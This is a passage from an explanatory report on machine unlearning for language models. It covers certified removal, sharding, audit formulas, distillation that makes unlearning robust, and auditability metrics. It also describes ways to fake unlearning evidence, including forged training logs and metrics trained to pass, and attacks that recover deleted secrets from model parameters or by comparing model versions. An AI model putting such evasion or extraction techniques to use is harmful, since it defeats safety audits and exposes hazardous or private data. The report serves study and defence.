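Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping most of a network fixed and using certified removal only for a linear classifier on top. On photographs of scenes, accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 percent, but the classifier could unlearn over 10,000 images before it needed retraining. If the fixed part also learned from data that somebody might want deleted, the developer can train it with DP and add the two privacy budgets. On pictures of house numbers, at $\varepsilon \approx 0.1$, this combination was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 22.7 percent for a network trained entirely with DP. But nearly all of a language model's knowledge would be in the fixed part, so if that part were pretrained without DP, certified removal from the last layer would not remove a memorized recipe.

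*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) describes newer methods that add noise at each update or approximate the Hessian. It also describes a way to reduce the computation needed for exact retraining, in which the developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their outputs. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it.

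With 100 shards, deleting item A would mean repeating about 1 percent of a full training run. The ten sequences of item B would probably be spread over nine or ten shards, so deleting them would mean repeating about 10 percent. Item C would be in every shard, so the developer would have to retrain everything. Each of the 100 models would also learn from only 1 percent of the data, which is a serious drawback because language models benefit from more data. No method so far appears to have produced a useful certificate for a large language model trained in the ordinary way.

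### Unlearning without the original data

Another drawback of retraining is that the developer has to keep the training data. Huang and Canonne point out that anyone who breaks into the server could then steal data that users wanted deleted. If the data is hazardous, the developer would be keeping a permanent archive of dangerous documents. A method that works without the archive would be safer. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) proposes one, though there is a limit to how little a developer can keep.

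*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies removal procedures that receive only the model and the examples to forget. It proves that for some learning methods, such procedures cannot closely match retraining, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion.

For example, the numbers 1 and 9 have an average of 5, and so do 3, 3 and 9. Deleting the 9 should leave an average of 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. A procedure given only the 5 and the 9 cannot tell the two datasets apart, so any answer it gives will be wrong for at least one of them. It could compute the right answer if it also had the count of numbers, but training kept only the average.

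Unlearning is still possible in some cases. The count was enough for averages, and Sekhari and colleagues use a summary whose size does not grow with the dataset. But Radić and her co-authors also prove lower bounds on how much a learning algorithm must memorize about its data to handle arbitrary deletion requests in this way. A model built for easy deletion may need to retain more than an ordinary model does. That could suit a company that expects deletion requests from its users, but somebody worried about hazardous knowledge would want the model to retain less.

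### Testing how close a model is to the reference

Without a proof, developers have to estimate how close an unlearned model is to a retrained one. Based on the definition, they can run the unlearning procedure many times, retrain many reference models, and have an attacker try to tell the two groups apart. The audit formula for DP then converts the attacker's success into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. If the attacker correctly flags 30 percent of the unlearned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the retrained ones, $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

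A 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, scored its entries in a similar way. Contestants were given a model trained to estimate people's ages from photographs and had to make it forget some of those photographs. The organizers estimated an $\varepsilon$ for each forgotten photograph. They also scored the model's remaining accuracy, because ruining the model would also erase what it had learned from the photographs.

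The score can only detect failures that happen fairly often. With 500 models in each group, the lowest nonzero rate a tester can observe is 1 in 500, so the estimate of $\varepsilon$ cannot go above about 6.2. If one unlearning run in 10,000 left a secret behind, the tester would almost certainly miss it. Training 500 reference models is also infeasible for a large language model.

The *Hubble* models offer a comparison that takes less compute, and Wei and colleagues intended them partly as an unlearning benchmark. A tester can try to unlearn the inserted texts from one model and use its counterpart, trained without them, as the reference. Wei and colleagues chose the insertions at random, so the tester can also compare an unlearned biography with similar ones that were absent from both models' training data. But there is only one reference for each combination of model size and training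 data, which is too few to estimate a probability. The tester can check whether the unlearned model scores about the same as the reference, but a match is a much weaker result than a small $\varepsilon$.

Whether a model appears to have unlearned something also depends on the test. Xue and colleagues cite research in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another. They warn that a company could publish only the results that make it look compliant.

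### The same outputs with different parameters

Making a language model unlearn something usually means training it a little more. One common method raises the loss on the unwanted text while lowering it on other text. Another trains the model to guess at random on the unwanted subject, and a third pushes its internal activations on that subject in a random direction. All three can make a model appear to lack the knowledge, but a few more training steps on the subject often bring it back, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

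Lee, Foote and colleagues tested whether this happens because the methods are crude, in which case a model that imitated the retrained reference perfectly would have no knowledge left to recover. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly identical.

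When the researchers trained both models on Korean again, the copy learned it much faster than the reference. A third model, which started from random parameters and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the reference. The same happened with arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

On the researchers' data, the first copy and the reference gave almost identical answers, so a tester who looked only at answers would have passed both. The formal definition is stricter because it covers the parameters and anything a person later does with them, including further training. To test for hazardous knowledge, a tester therefore has to try to retrain the ability, particularly if the developer plans to make the model downloadable.

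The third model also suggests a remedy. In distillation, which companies already use to make smaller and cheaper models, a new model learns from the output probabilities of an old one. Lee, Foote and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the resulting model into a randomly initialized one. The new model relearned the ability far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as one trained on filtered data.

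Item A shows why this might work. Suppose an unlearned model gives each possible digit of the code a probability of one in ten, but traces of the code remain in its parameters. The new model never receives those parameters. Even if the distillation texts include the page with the code, the new model is trained to match the ten equal probabilities, not the digit on the page.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried a compromise. They damaged the unlearned model instead of discarding it, then used distillation to repair it:

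$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha \beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model survives. With a larger $\alpha$, the model resisted relearning better but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent as much computation, and it required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

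These tests rather favoured the method, because Korean is easy to separate from English. The researchers also tried it on Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, using the WMDP proxy questions. It made unlearning more robust too, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88 percent, and some other methods balanced robustness and usefulness about as well. Lee, Foote and colleagues think this is because they distilled on very little text, equal to 0.015 percent of the original training data. A large company could use far more, but until one does, it is uncertain how well the method would work on a dangerous subject that overlaps with useful science.

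### Evidence that a developer can manufacture

People who ask a company to delete their data may also want some evidence that it did. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, therefore judge unlearning by four criteria:

- Forgetting: the model no longer gives the deleted facts in its answers.
- Retention: it still gives the other facts.
- Leakage: an outsider cannot tell from its answers which facts the company deleted.
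- Auditability: the company can show a clear difference between the deleted data and the rest.

For the last criterion, the company compares the original model with the unlearned one. For each token of an answer, it subtracts the unlearned model's log-probability from the original model's, then averages these gaps over the answer. The average gap should be large for deleted facts and near zero for retained ones. The auditability score is the probability that a randomly chosen deleted answer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one.

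None of the eleven unlearning methods tested on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, met all four criteria. Ten failed on retention, and three of those failed only on retention. The remaining method, DPO, failed only on leakage. It trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know" to questions about the deleted facts, which an outsider can easily notice.

This leakage may not matter for hazardous knowledge, since it does little harm if people can tell that a model has unlearned a poison recipe. Without the leakage criterion, DPO would pass, but that mostly shows how lenient the other three criteria are. None of them involves trying to train the knowledge back into the model, so a model that had only learned to say "I don't know" could meet all three.

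Tiwary and colleagues add two steps that improve the scores of existing methods. The first, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model further until the average gap on deleted answers reaches a set margin, while holding the gap on other answers near zero. The second, GapVeil, applies when the system answers a question. The original model, which has unlearned nothing, writes a draft, and the system calculates the gap for that draft. If the gap is small enough, the user sees the draft. Otherwise the original model writes another without the content words of the rejected one.

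The table gives average scores for the eleven methods before and after these additions. Higher scores are better in every row, and a leakage score of 1 means that the outsider does no better than chance. The TOFU results are for an 8-billion-parameter model that had to unlearn a tenth of the data.

| Criterion | TOFU before | TOFU after | News articles before | News articles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
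| Forgetting | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Retention | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Leakage | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Auditability | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The method does well on TOFU, but on news articles its retention score fell by a third. That test had about as many deleted articles as retained ones, and the two sets shared many names and themes, so the system often rejected correct answers about articles it was supposed to keep. Dangerous knowledge tends to overlap with useful knowledge in the same way.

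The scores are very weak evidence about hazardous knowledge in the parameters. GapWiden trains a model on the same quantity that the company then reports as evidence, so a high auditability score shows that this training succeeded. GapVeil is an output filter that uses the unlearned model as a detector, and the model that writes the answers has not unlearned anything. Such a filter can be useful when people can only reach the model through a company's servers, but this one can still return an answer that fails its test. If the first draft and three more all fail, the system returns the one with the smallest gap.

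The margin could even make a secret easier to find. Suppose the original model has memorized item A completely, and GapWiden pushes the average gap on its digits to 6, the margin used in the experiments. The unlearned model then gives each correct digit a probability of about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 10 for a model that had never seen the code. Anyone with the parameters could recover the code by choosing the *least* likely digit at every position.

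Tiwary and colleagues assume that the parameters of both models stay secret, and warn that using the method on a downloadable model would carry severe privacy risks. Their literature review describes related attacks that already work against other unlearning methods, in which attackers reconstruct deleted text by comparing a model's answers before and after unlearning. A developer who releases a downloadable model and later replaces it with a cleaned version should expect somebody to compare the two, and the differences may show exactly what the developer considered dangerous.

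### Auditing the procedure

If a company can fake a good score, an auditor may prefer to check how it made the model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor can check only that process, because an auditor cannot tell from the parameters alone which data produced them.

Thudi and colleagues consider a company that claims to have retrained without a certain record but has not changed the model. It submits a log with saved copies of the model from throughout training and the batch of data used at each step. The auditor repeats each step and checks that the result matches, allowing for small differences between computers. But a training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. The company can therefore replace every batch in the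 log that included the record with a batch that lacks the record but has almost the same effect. Thudi and colleagues did this successfully with standard models and datasets.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to define unlearning by closeness to a retrained model's parameters, since the same parameters could come from data with or without the record. This seems right about tests that compare two particular models. It applies less to certified removal, which is a property of the whole procedure and covers all the models it might produce. But an auditor still needs to know that the company ran the procedure. For this, Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a computer ran a given program correctly.

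Even a perfect audit of this kind cannot show that a model has lost hazardous knowledge. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a castle from toy bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, the builder can return the other friend's unused brick and leave the castle standing. Thudi and colleagues ask whether that would be acceptable. Perhaps it would be in a dispute over personal data. But if ten web pages contain item B and the developer deletes one, nine copies remain. The model could still recite the code even if an accurate log proved that the developer did not use the tenth page.

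### When the reference is dangerous too

The same problem affects every method that uses a retrained reference. Suppose a developer decides that a model should not know item C, the usual way of solving quadratic equations, and finds 100 of the 20,000 documents that explain it. The retrained reference would still learn from the other 19,900. Deleting 100 documents lowers the signal for item C only from 420 to 418, by the rough signal-to-noise estimate for VaultGemma. The reference would solve quadratic equations about as well as the original model, and so would a model that matched the reference perfectly.

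| Item | What the developer deletes | What the reference still learns from | What a perfect score would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a code in one sequence | The sequence | Nothing that contains the code | The model can only guess the code |
| B, a code in ten sequences | The seven that a search found | Three sequences | The model knows the code as well as if it had seen it three times |
| C, a method in 20,000 documents | 100 documents | 19,900 documents | The model can still use the method |

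A score based on the reference would even count against a developer who succeeded. Suppose 95 percent of retrained models would solve a certain equation, but only 1 percent of the developer's unlearned models would. That is a very good result if the goal is to remove the method for solving it. But the unlearned models now differ so much from the reference on this equation that $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 95$, or about 4.6, which looks like a failure to unlearn.

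The definition serves its purpose, which is to give people control over their own data. That control does not entitle the author of one algebra textbook to make a model forget algebra. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), draws the same distinction between removing data and removing knowledge. It notes that a request to remove a fact or an ability may not correspond to any known set of training records, and that a conveniently chosen set may omit some of the records that taught it. It adds that DP does not help with such a request either, because DP limits the influence of training data but does not remove chosen information afterwards.

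The right reference for item C would be a model trained without any of the 20,000 documents, but a developer who could find them all would probably have filtered them out before training.

The 100 documents are still useful if the developer treats them as examples of an unwanted ability instead of records to delete, as Lee, Foote and colleagues do with such texts. In their language experiment, half of the training data taught the model Korean, but they could suppress it almost completely with labelled examples equal to less than 0.01 percent of the data. The 100 algebra documents might likewise be enough to suppress quadratic equations in general, and distillation could then make the result harder to reverse. The developer would give up any $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee, because no retrained model corresponds to the goal.

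Success then has to be defined by something a tester can measure without a reference. Xu, Du and colleagues suggest that the tester decide in advance how much of the unwanted knowledge may remain, how much useful ability the model has to keep, and which attacks to try. The model passes only if it stays within these limits under every attack. For item C, the developer might require that the model solve fewer than 1 percent of new equations, even after being trained on algebra for a thousand steps. Xu, Du and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system again after each update. A model that can search the web can look up textbook material that it no longer remembers.
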